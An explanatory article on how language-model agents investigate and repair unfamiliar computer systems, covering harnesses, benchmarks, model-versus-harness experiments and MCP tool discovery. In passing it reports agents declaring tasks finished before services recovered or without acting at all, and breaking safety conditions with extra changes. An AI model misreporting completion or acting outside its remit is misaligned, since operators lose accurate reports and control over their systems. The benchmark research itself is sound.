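# How language-model agents operate in computer systems they have not seen before, and how their reliability is measured

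## What an agent must find out in a system it has not seen before

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies now use such agents for work that system administrators used to do by hand, such as finding out why a website has stopped taking orders and fixing it. Engineers call this work site reliability engineering. An agent usually starts such a job knowing a lot about software in general but nothing about the particular system. It has to work out which machines and programs exist, how they depend on each other, and what it is allowed to access or change. It then has to complete dozens of steps that build on one another, so an early mistake can ruin the later ones.

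Agents have become much better at this in a short time. In *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agents with the strongest models of the day resolved 11.4 percent of the site-reliability scenarios. A year later, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reused problems from ITBench and a similar benchmark, and the best agent repaired the fault in 83.3 percent of its attempts. On thirteen problems involving kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks, such as failing disks, the same agent repaired the fault in 59.0 percent of attempts. It both repaired the fault and correctly named the cause in only 17.9 percent.

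### The loop and the harness

The model only produces text. The harness, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools, memory and limits, does everything else (some papers call it a "scaffold"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a request to run a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model responds with a message that contains no tool request.

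Whatever the agent learns about a system during a job has to stay in the conversation or in files it can reread. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, but the conversation has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out details that seemed unimportant earlier.

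The starting text also contains little information about the system. Apart from any notes users have left for the agent, Codex's opening prompt names the current folder and the command shell, and gives some rules about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission. The agent has to look up the rest. How well it does so depends on the harness as well as the model, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of both working together.

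### What there is to find

Suppose an operator tells an agent that checkout fails in an online shop. OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains open standards for monitoring software, publishes such a shop as a demonstration, and Clark and colleagues run it in their tests. OpenTelemetry's *Demo Architecture* maps 25 components written in a dozen programming languages.

Most of these components are services, which are running programs that answer requests from other programs or from users. Each service has an interface, the set of requests it accepts. For example, the cart service might accept only requests to add an item and to return the contents of a cart. Services run on hosts, which are physical or virtual machines on a network. A large site spreads its services across a cluster, a group of hosts managed together, and usually uses a program called Kubernetes to start the services and restart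 them when they crash.

Kubernetes runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod. Pods come and go, so other programs reach them through a lasting service name. Kubernetes' *Discovery* reference describes a separate record, the EndpointSlice, that lists the pods currently available under each name. A service name can therefore exist when there is no pod to handle its requests. Kubernetes' *Debug Services* guide describes this as a problem that occurs fairly often in new installations.

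An agent can't watch any of this directly, so it relies on telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. Logs are lines of text that a program writes as it works. Metrics are numbers over time, such as failed requests per minute. A trace follows one request from service to service, and programmers can add markers to it. For example, the code in OpenTelemetry's *Checkout Service* adds an event named "prepared" and another named "charged", which includes the payment's transaction number.

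Permissions limit what the agent can see and change. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real shop and business software. The agent runs in a single pod, has no general credentials for the cluster, and reads metrics and logs through a read-only interface. Depending on the task, it also gets a few specific repair commands, a limited shell inside selected pods, or the source code of one service, which it may edit and rebuild.

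### Three ways a system can be unfamiliar

The shop runs on software that any current model has seen many times in training, but the training text can't show which service calls which in this shop, under what names, or with what settings. Knowing the software can even mislead an agent. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests deployment using only applications written from scratch, so that models could not remember them from training. Its services also have quirks, such as a slow warm-up or a database connection that opens only on first use, that cause settings copied from elsewhere to fail.

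When operators have written their own tool, such as a command that resets passwords, and supply a manual with it, the agent has to learn the tool from the manual. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes this as understanding documentation instead of recalling memorised patterns of use. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on programming interfaces that had changed after their training. Adding the documentation to a short description of the change raised the share of code that ran by 57.42 percent. But in 42.1 percent of the cases where a model still failed to adopt the new interface, it ignored the specification in the prompt or fell back on old calls. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) notes that even an agent that follows an accurate manual can go wrong, because it still has to turn the text into valid arguments and carry identifiers from one call to the next.

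An agent must also find out the rules that nobody has written down. For example, the shop may keep customers' carts only in the cache's memory, and everyone on the team knows not to restart the cache on a busy afternoon. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) calls tools without adequate documentation a pervasive problem in deployed systems. It adds that some tools can't be fully explained. The makers of a search engine, for instance, often don't know the best way to query it.

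Researchers study this last problem mostly in games, where they can be sure that the rules are hidden. *DiG-bench* (Battleday and colleagues, 2026) tells human players and agents that they must discover the rules, but doesn't explain how any particular game works. In one game, the agent submits strings of characters to learn which ones satisfy a secret rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. The strongest model won 71.4 percent of the time overall and 40 percent on the two hardest tiers, according to figures repeated in *Schema* (2026), while at least one human solved every game on a first attempt. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grid puzzles both with and without the rules. Providing the rules raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from 59.9 to 97.8 on a score of efficiency relative to human players, but raised a much smaller model by only 2.1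 points. Nearly all of the strong model's difficulty therefore lay in finding the rules, while the smaller model could make little use of the rules it was given.

It's hard to say how far this carries over to computer systems, because a game designer can remove everything familiar, while a real workplace has many familiar features. An agent will probably find a mixture, such as a cluster manager it already knows, an in-house tool with a manual, and a few unwritten rules that rarely apply.

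### The checkout failure, step by step

In the shop example, someone has set a wrong password on the running cache, a fault that Clark and colleagues inject. The cache is a fast data store called Valkey, where the cart service keeps its data. Suppose the agent may read telemetry and settings but no stored passwords, and may use two repair commands. One restarts the cart service, and the other resets the cache's password to the value in the shop's stored configuration. The steps below illustrate how a good attempt might go.

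1. The agent lists the pods. It gets back about two dozen names with a status beside each, and sees that the cart pod keeps restarting. Nothing in the list connects the cart to checkout, so this is a lead and no more.

2. It reads traces of failed purchases. Checkout calls seven components directly (cart, currency, payment, email, a message queue, the product catalogue and shipping), and four more stand behind those, so the fault could start in a dozen places. The traces break off at the call to the cart, and none contains the "prepared" event. That clears payment and ties the restarting pod to the complaint. It also tells the agent whose logs to open next.

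3. From the cart's logs it infers a cause. The cart reaches the cache over the network, fails to open a session and exits. The pod also has a low memory limit, and running out of memory would crash it too. But then Kubernetes would normally have recorded that it killed the pod for exceeding its limit, and it has no such record. A network connection that works followed by a session that fails fits a rejected password much better.

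4. It makes the change that this inference calls for: it resets the cache's password and restarts the cart service so that it connects afresh. Had it settled on memory in step 3, it would have raised the limit here and fixed nothing.

5. It checks. A cart pod that stays up is encouraging, but the complaint was about checkout. So the agent looks for new traces that contain both "prepared" and "charged", watches the rate of failed purchases for some minutes under real traffic, and confirms that the running password matches the stored one, so that the next restart doesn't bring the failure back.

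Most of this work is reading, and that is also true for real agents. Of the tool calls that Clark and colleagues recorded, 60 to 72 percent were Kubernetes commands that only inspect the system. Agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before their first repair action.

### Four abilities that can fail separately

If the agent fails in the shop, the failure alone doesn't reveal much about the cause. *Lightweight Tool Probing* points out that, with tools, a failed task looks the same whether the agent never investigated, investigated and got nothing usable, or had the evidence and didn't apply it. It helps to separate the four things the agent had to do: discover the relevant fact, recognise that it mattered, act on it and confirm the result. There is evidence of agents failing at each.

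In another of Clark and colleagues' problems, set in the same shop, the frontend lacked a setting it needed. Two of the agents missed this because they did not inspect the frontend in any of their attempts. One focused on a low memory limit elsewhere and the other on the tracing software, and both then stopped looking.

The password fault shows a failure of recognition. Agents saw that the network check succeeded and the database connection failed, and still often blamed memory. In one attempt the agent brought up the password-setting command several times as a possible cause and then went with memory anyway. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured this gap by planting complete solutions in test environments. In a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37 to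 50 percent. (Some of that could be restraint, since a file that contains the answer looks like a cheat.)

An agent can also diagnose a fault correctly and still fail to repair it. After a correct diagnosis, the agents in SREGym repaired the failure in 68 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the agent. But repair depends less strictly on diagnosis than the five steps suggest. The agents still repaired 22 to 62 percent of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes because a standard remedy happened to work and sometimes because the failure persisted and they tried again.

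Confirming that a repair worked is easy to overlook, and Fu and colleagues found many failures at this step. In 55 percent of the attempts with usable records, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 59 percent of those attempts passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety condition, often by making another change after the correct one.

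### Runs, verifiers and pass@1

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, and a verifier is the check that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "grader", and Clark and colleagues call the check an "oracle". A good verifier examines the state of the system rather than the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

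Pass@1 is the share of single runs that succeed. Fu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 15 times on each of their 20 tasks, and 177 of the 300 runs passed, a pass@1 of 59 percent. The agent's success varied widely by task, from all 15 runs on three tasks to none on four.

What an agent must find out also depends on what the verifier checks. In SREGym, which grades both diagnosis and repair, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 identified the right cause in 72.6 percent of runs, repaired the system in 75.6 percent and did both in 60.7 percent. Fu and colleagues don't grade the diagnosis, but they keep traffic flowing after the agent has finished, restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and fail any run that damaged protected data or changed something outside the agent's remit. Ding and colleagues discard the running system and rebuild it from the configuration files the agent submitted,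 so an agent that had only reset the password on the live cache would get no credit, even if customers were buying again.

### Three views of what would help

Researchers disagree about what mainly limits agents, and the agent that saw the password evidence but blamed memory is a fair test case. Some attribute the mistake to the model and its harness. They argue that a stronger model would have weighed the two explanations properly, and that a better harness would have kept the evidence in the model's context or made it test its guess before acting.

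Another view is that agents should not have to guess how a service works. If each service published a description of what it accepts, what it depends on and how it is set up, in a form agents can query, most of the investigation would be unnecessary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to list its tools to an agent and accept calls to them, is a step toward this.

The third view is based on the fact that this agent already had the evidence. On this view, agents look around by habit, collect what they expected to find and carry on with their original plan, so they would read a fuller description of the system and ignore it too. They need to be able to change their plan because of something they found, and training would have to teach them to do that.

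## The case for stronger models and the case for better harnesses

The view that an agent's mistakes come from both its model and its harness combines two claims that lead to different advice. A company should get the best model it can and keep the harness simple if a strong enough model can work out almost any system from an ordinary command line. But if tools and memory determine how much of its ability a model can use on a task, redesigning them may help more than waiting for the next model.

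### Learning a system from the command line

The case for stronger models starts from the command line, where a user types the name of a program and reads what it prints. Most programs print a list of their options on request, other commands list files and running programs, and error messages often explain what went wrong. Models have seen an enormous amount of such text in training. On this view, a capable model needs little beyond the command line, because it can look up whatever it doesn't know.

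Suppose an operator asks an agent to stop an in-house program called "orders" from filling a server's disk with logs. The agent checks how full each disk is and which folders are largest, and finds a 38-gigabyte log file. Linux systems usually include logrotate, a program that renames old logs, starts new ones and deletes the oldest. The agent lists logrotate's settings folder and sees files for the web server and the database but none for orders. It reads the web server's file to learn how the company writes these settings.

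The manual describes a test mode that shows what logrotate would do without changing anything. The agent writes a settings file for orders, runs the test and gets an error: logrotate is skipping the log because a group of ordinary users can write to its folder, which is a security risk. The error message also includes the fix, which is to add a line specifying the user and group logrotate should act as. The agent lists the folder to see who owns it, adds the line and runs the test again without errors. At each step, the agent gets the information it needs from the output of the previous command.

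The last step is harder. The agent runs the rotation for real and again gets no error. But orders still has the old file open, so it keeps writing to that file under its new name, and the new file stays empty. The agent will notice only if it checks whether the new file is growing. It can then use an option in the manual for programs that can't close and reopen their logs. A stronger model is more likely to make that check, while a harness with a convenient logrotate tool wouldn't necessarily prompt the agent to make it.

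### Terminal-Bench and its minimal harness

*Terminal-Bench* (Merrill et al., 2026) turned this kind of work into a benchmark of 89 tasks. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, a set of automatic tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The tasks include system administration, such as configuring a server, as well as compiling code, training a model and analysing scientific data. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the model has to understand the state of the computer and plan the steps without being given an explicit list.

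Some companies' harnesses don't accept other companies' models, so Terminal-Bench's developers wrote their own, called Terminus. Terminal-Bench describes it as a neutral test bed, kept simple on purpose. The current version, Terminus 2, sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). It has no separate tools for searching or editing files. If models needed much more than a command line, they should do badly with Terminus 2.

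They do very well. When Merrill et al. published the benchmark, the best agents scored below 65 percent. The developers then fixed defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1, which raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. In October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.64 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 87.27 percent, both in Terminus 2. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4 percent in Codex. Different organisations list the two figures, but on their face OpenAI's more elaborate harness added almost nothing. (With so few tasks left to fail, there was also little room for it to add anything.)

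The differences are somewhat larger for earlier models. The table gives accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, taken from the leaderboard as of July 2026, for every model listed with both Terminus 2 and its maker's harness.

| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
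| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

Five of the six models scored higher in their maker's harness than in Terminus 2, and the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, scored higher in Terminus 2. Only the gaps for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are larger than the sum of the two scores' margins of error. Within Terminus 2, the highest and lowest of the six models' scores are 14.3 points apart.

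A time limit can make a harness look more important than it is. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re moved an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2, and its accuracy on version 2.1 of the benchmark fell by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they gave each task a larger budget, so they attribute it to time rather than ability. A company with a broken website may still care that an agent is slow, but slowness is a different problem from being unable to find the answer.

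The developers have since made the benchmark harder. The best models scored about 34 percent on version 3.0. For version 4.0, the developers fixed 19 tasks, dropped eight and gave agents eight hours for each of the remaining 66, a limit the strongest models rarely reach. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1.

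### What tools and memory can add

The first argument for better harnesses is that a model receives only what the harness passes to it. In the log example, a command that lists every file on the server might print far more text than fits in the model's context window. The harness then determines which part the model receives.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues made the best-known early case for better harnesses in *SWE-agent* (2024). They proposed that language models, like human programmers, should have an interface designed for them. Their agent fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Its harness displayed files 100 lines at a time, summarised search results, rejected edits with syntax errors and kept only the last five command outputs in full. On 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent with this interface and 11.0 percent with an ordinary command line.

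Small changes to the harness's design had large effects. The score fell to 12.7 percent when the harness displayed whole files and to 15.0 percent when it kept the full history of outputs. A search tool that stepped through matches one at a time lowered it to 12.0 percent, worse than the 15.7 percent with no search tool, because the agent tended to page through every match.

Those results come from a model that is very weak by current standards, and stronger models seem to need this help less. The SWE-agent project now offers mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line and doesn't shorten the conversation. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on 45 difficult repairs, apparently because it could do the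 same work with the remaining tools.

For smaller models, the way a system divides its functions into tools still makes a clear difference. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 scenarios in settings such as smart homes, warehouses and farms, offering the same functions through MCP in four ways. In the smart home, the finest division has eight tools, such as one that reads a sensor and another that creates an automation rule. The next has four broader tools, including one that sets the mode of a whole room. The third has two, one for reading information and one for making changes. The last has a single tool, and the agent must specify the operation in the arguments it passes with each call.

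Fewer tools make it easier to choose one but harder to fill in the arguments. Nine models, with between 268 million and 20.9 billion parameters, made 8,748 runs in total, with these averages:

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

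Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. When agents had only one tool, they never called it in more than a quarter of runs. Some declared the task complete without doing anything, and others tried to call tools from their training that the server didn't have.

Even here, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of division. Averaged over the four divisions, the best model completed 76 percent of tasks and the worst 19 percent, while the best and worst divisions were only 13 points apart. Paschalides and colleagues also stress that a model with 3.2 billion parameters and the right tools beat one with 20.9 billion and the wrong ones. But the smaller model also won when both had four tools, by 61 percent to 44, and over half of the larger model's runs ended in errors, mostly because it wrote malformed tool calls. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about tool design.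 The servers were also simulations that returned fixed responses, and none of the models was close to the strongest now available.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in security exercises on simulated networks with many hosts. Models that failed when they had to issue low-level commands completed some of the exercises when they used Incalmo, a harness that accepts high-level commands and handles the details.

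*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects even larger gaps from HAL, a public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent in SWE-agent and 34 percent in HAL's general-purpose harness, and GPT-5 fell from 46 percent to 12 percent. Some gaps of this kind reflect how well the harness was connected to the test. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to a coding benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. An agent scores low, however good its tools are, if its work never reaches the verifier in the right form.

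### What would separate the two views

To find out how much the model and the harness each contribute, researchers need to run every combination of several models and several harnesses on the same tasks. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for such an experiment. A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is its average score across all models minus the overall average. If those were the only influences, adding both effects to the overall average would predict the score of any pair. A difference between the actual and predicted scores can come from chance or from an interaction, which means the model and harness suit each other unusually well or badly. Researchers can repeat the runs to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance.

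*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. The average score across all 70 model-harness pairs was 65.0. The model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8, or 12.2 below the overall average, and the harness Goose averaged 62.5, or 2.5 below. If these two differences simply added up, Qwen would have scored 50.3 in Goose, but it scored 25.9. GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher in Goose than in any of the other six harnesses, so testing Goose only with Qwen would have wrongly suggested that it was a terrible harness.

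Results from each laboratory's own harness can't be used for this calculation. Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0 lists GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 34.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 33.8 percent. The gap between those scores reflects differences between the models, differences between the harnesses, and how well each model suits its harness. The models could be equally good, or one could be better but have the worse harness.

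A laboratory's choice of harness can change which of two companies appears to be ahead, even if neither has done anything dishonest. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for Terminal-Bench 2.1. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent and got about 81 for GPT-5.5 and 82.7 for its own Opus 4.8.

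Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied much less. If a laboratory trains its model in its own harness, the model's advantage there doesn't show that the harness is better designed. Some harnesses also change how much reasoning the model does, and Epoch AI warns that an outside tester may be unable to see or correct this.

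### What the crossed experiments found

The largest of these experiments, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), found that scores varied far more between models than between harnesses, except among the highest-scoring models. It tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and made 900 attempts with each of 94 of the 95 possible model-harness pairs. Among the 18 models tested in all five harnesses, the best and worst models in a given harness were typically 47.9 points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for a given model were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6.

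The 47.9 points depend heavily on which models took part, since they ranged from the strongest available to GPT-6 Luna, which passed 18.8 percent of attempts. Picking the five highest scorers has the opposite bias, because their scores are bound to be close. But many companies are choosing among models like these, and for them the harness may matter about as much as the model. Chance accounts for part of the harness gap. With 900 attempts behind each score, the scores of five identical harnesses would typically spread over two or three points.

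The scores call for some caution. Six of the people who wrote *ShellBench* maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses, although it came third on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9 percent of the individual criteria they checked.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) estimates that the model accounts for 81 percent of the variation in agents' ability, the harness for 14 percent and the pairing of the two for 5 percent. It infers ability using a statistical method from educational testing that adjusts for task difficulty. But these shares are based on only ten models and ten harnesses, and the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

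Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, covered many more kinds of work. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus 2 and its maker's harness. After they adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The design was only partly crossed, because Codex ran only OpenAI's models and Claude Code ran only Anthropic's. They also noticed that the makers' harnesses let agents keep revising their work, while Terminus 2 pushed them through a fixed sequence of planning, acting and finishing. The fixed sequence hurt performance on tasks that needed repeated corrections, a difference that the averages could hide.

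Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same agent does, which none of these figures shows. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode, on 45 repairs that would each take a person more than an hour. They then measured the share of tasks that changed from pass to fail or the reverse between two runs. The median share was 13 percent when nothing changed between runs, 13 percent when the harness changed and 26 percent when the model changed. Averaged over the seven models, no harness had a detectable lead. In a small check on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one model passed 19, 20 and 20 of 50 tasks in the three harnesses.

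With only 45 tasks, the comparison would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. Liu and Han therefore ran four of the models on a set of 445 repairs. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average on this set, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 2 points. Liu and Han measured Claude Code's standing instructions and tool definitions at 16,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and mini-SWE-agent's at 800, so the result is strong evidence that a longer prompt and more tools do not reliably help.

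They still found a few large effects, in opposite directions. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Claude Code, unlike OpenCode, prompted the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at that limit, 33 failed. On the 45 harder repairs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A company can't assume that the best harness for one model will suit its next one.

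Stronger models may be less sensitive to the harness, as proponents of stronger models would expect. In Yao and colleagues' results, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. But those scores include partial credit, and an operator whose website is down will care much more about full completion. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little between harnesses, yet the share of tasks it completed in full differed by 9.1 points. Some of that difference is probably chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once.

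Harnesses also differ in how an agent gets information, which matters in an unfamiliar system. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed a bank's conduct rules in five harness designs. Overall scores for the designs ranged from 87.3 to 92.1 percent. The model qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest score of any model, 93.6 percent, when the harness included a reviewer, and the lowest, 82.1 percent, when it could reach the rules only by searching for them. In the search design, deepseek-v4-flash tied for first, but it came last or tied for last in three others. The overall evidence that the effect of harness design varies by model is suggestive but not conclusive. It is consistent with some models being better than others at looking for rules they haven't been given.

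Most of these experiments compare finished, general-purpose products that resemble one another. Liu and Han's three harnesses all let the model run ordinary commands, so even in the least elaborate one it could search files, read manuals and write small programs. That such products perform about equally well may just mean that a command line is already a good interface for software repair, so it doesn't show that interfaces don't matter. SWE-agent, MCP-GRANITE and Incalmo changed the commands themselves and found clearer effects, but the first two used models far weaker than today's best. A more direct test would put several of the strongest current models into an unfamiliar cluster, once with a plain command line and once with commands designed for that cluster.

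A harness can greatly change the cost of a run without changing the pass rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode and found no detectable gain in repairs. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs of the three harnesses were within 10 percent of each other. A short prompt doesn't guarantee a lower cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took more steps there and the harness sent the growing conversation again at each step.

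## The case for systems that describe themselves to agents

An agent with a command line learns about a system by investigating it, which takes time. The people who run a service usually already know what it does, which requests it accepts and which other services it calls. If they published that knowledge in a form that programs can query, an agent could look up much of what it now has to work out.

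A system's descriptions of itself help only if they are accurate and accessible to agents, and if agents do better work with them. The evidence on both points is mixed.

### How an agent asks what a service can do

MCP is the main standard for such descriptions. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced it in 2024 because a model without tools could only suggest steps for the user to carry out. The July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building on the standard. It also quotes Honeycomb, which stores and searches telemetry for its customers, as saying that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries it receives each month.

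In MCP, a "server" is a program that offers tools, wherever it runs. Suppose the online shop's operators write a server for the shop. Under the current version of the standard, an exchange might go like this.

1. The harness connects. It either starts the server as a program on its own host or sends requests to the server's web address. In earlier versions, the two sides first had to exchange messages to agree on a version and on optional features. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) removes this handshake, and every request now carries the same information itself. A harness that wants an overview first can send a request named "server/discover", which every server must be able to answer.

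2. The harness sends "tools/list". The server returns its tools and states how long the harness may reuse the list before asking again.

3. The harness puts the entries into the model's context. Each one has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes and the type of each. One entry might be "get_dependencies", with the description "Return the services that a given service calls" and one required argument, a piece of text named "service". An entry can also carry labels that mark a tool as read-only or as able to destroy data.

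4. The model chooses this tool and writes "checkout" as the argument. The harness sends both to the server in a "tools/call" request.

5. The server runs its own code and returns the seven components that checkout calls directly. It marks the result as complete. If it had needed something more, such as the user's confirmation, it would have returned a question instead, and the harness would have repeated the call with the answer attached.

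One call produced a list that the agent in the checkout example had to piece together from traces. The agent would still need the traces to find out which of the seven components the purchases stopped at.

When a tool has to keep information between calls, the server can issue an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. Model Context Protocol found that this works better than hiding the information in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools. The drawback is that the model has to copy the identifier correctly.

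MCP specifies the form of a description but not its content. A server for the shop could follow the standard fully while offering only one tool, which restarts the cart. The standard doesn't require developers to say what the cart depends on or how it is configured.

### Finding the server in the first place

The harness must locate a server before it can request a list of its tools. A registry is a catalogue of servers that programs can search. *MCPDisCo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three public registries. The official MCP Registry provides standardised information about each server for other programs to build on. Smithery also helps with publishing servers and connecting to them, and MCP.so sorts servers from the community into categories.

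The official MCP registry grew from 16,548 servers on July 14, 2026, to 24,135 on August 22, a net gain of about 195 a day, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026).

A catalogue of that size doesn't show an agent which server suits its task. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, point out that a server can match a task perfectly in meaning and still be useless if it needs a different programming language or operating environment. They also found that the entries' descriptions vary widely in completeness. This makes it harder to search by meaning and to check whether a server will work.

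### Why the agent can't just see every tool

The simplest approach is to put every available tool into the model's context, which works well for a few dozen tools. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) measured how many tokens this uses. In GitHub's MCP server, the tool that searches for software projects takes up 143 tokens, and all 26 tools together take up more than 4,600. A collection of 2,797 tools from 308 servers takes up 248,100 tokens, enough to fill or overflow the context window of many models before the agent has done anything.

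A long list of tools can also make a model choose the wrong one. Fei and colleagues gave three models requests from API-Bank, a set of conversations that call for tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 97.6 percent of the time when it saw only the few tools from the relevant domain, but 69.2 percent when it saw all 48. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 94.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose slightly. All three models are old, so today's best models probably lose little accuracy with lists of this length. Longer lists still cost more, because the models have to process more tokens.

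### How tool search works

Tool search shows the model only the tool descriptions that seem to fit the request. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness collects the descriptions from all the servers in advance and stores a vector for each. When a request arrives, the harness turns it into a vector too and shows the model the K tools whose vectors are most similar to it.

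For example, an agent for a shop with five tools might receive the request "find out why checkout fails". In this simplified example, the request's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the numbers stand roughly for purchases, monitoring and stored data. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a plain meaning. To compare the request's vector with a tool's, the harness multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For the tool that searches traces, whose vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

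| Tool | Vector | Similarity | Shown if K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search traces | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | yes |
| Refund an order | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | yes |
| Read logs | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | yes |
| List backups | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | no |
| Reset the cache's password | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | no |

If the cause is a wrong password on the cache, the agent needs tools to search traces, read logs and reset the password. The search found the first two. It also returned a tool that refunds orders, because refunds have to do with purchases. It missed the tool for resetting the password because the request doesn't mention a cache or a password. The person who wrote the request didn't know the cache was involved.

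Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues tested this method in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), using 140 requests and 121 tools from five servers, which handled files, a database, Slack messages, GitHub projects, and the time and weather. With K set to 3, the search had a hit rate of 97.1 percent, took less than a tenth of a second and cut the tokens used for tool descriptions by 99.6 percent.

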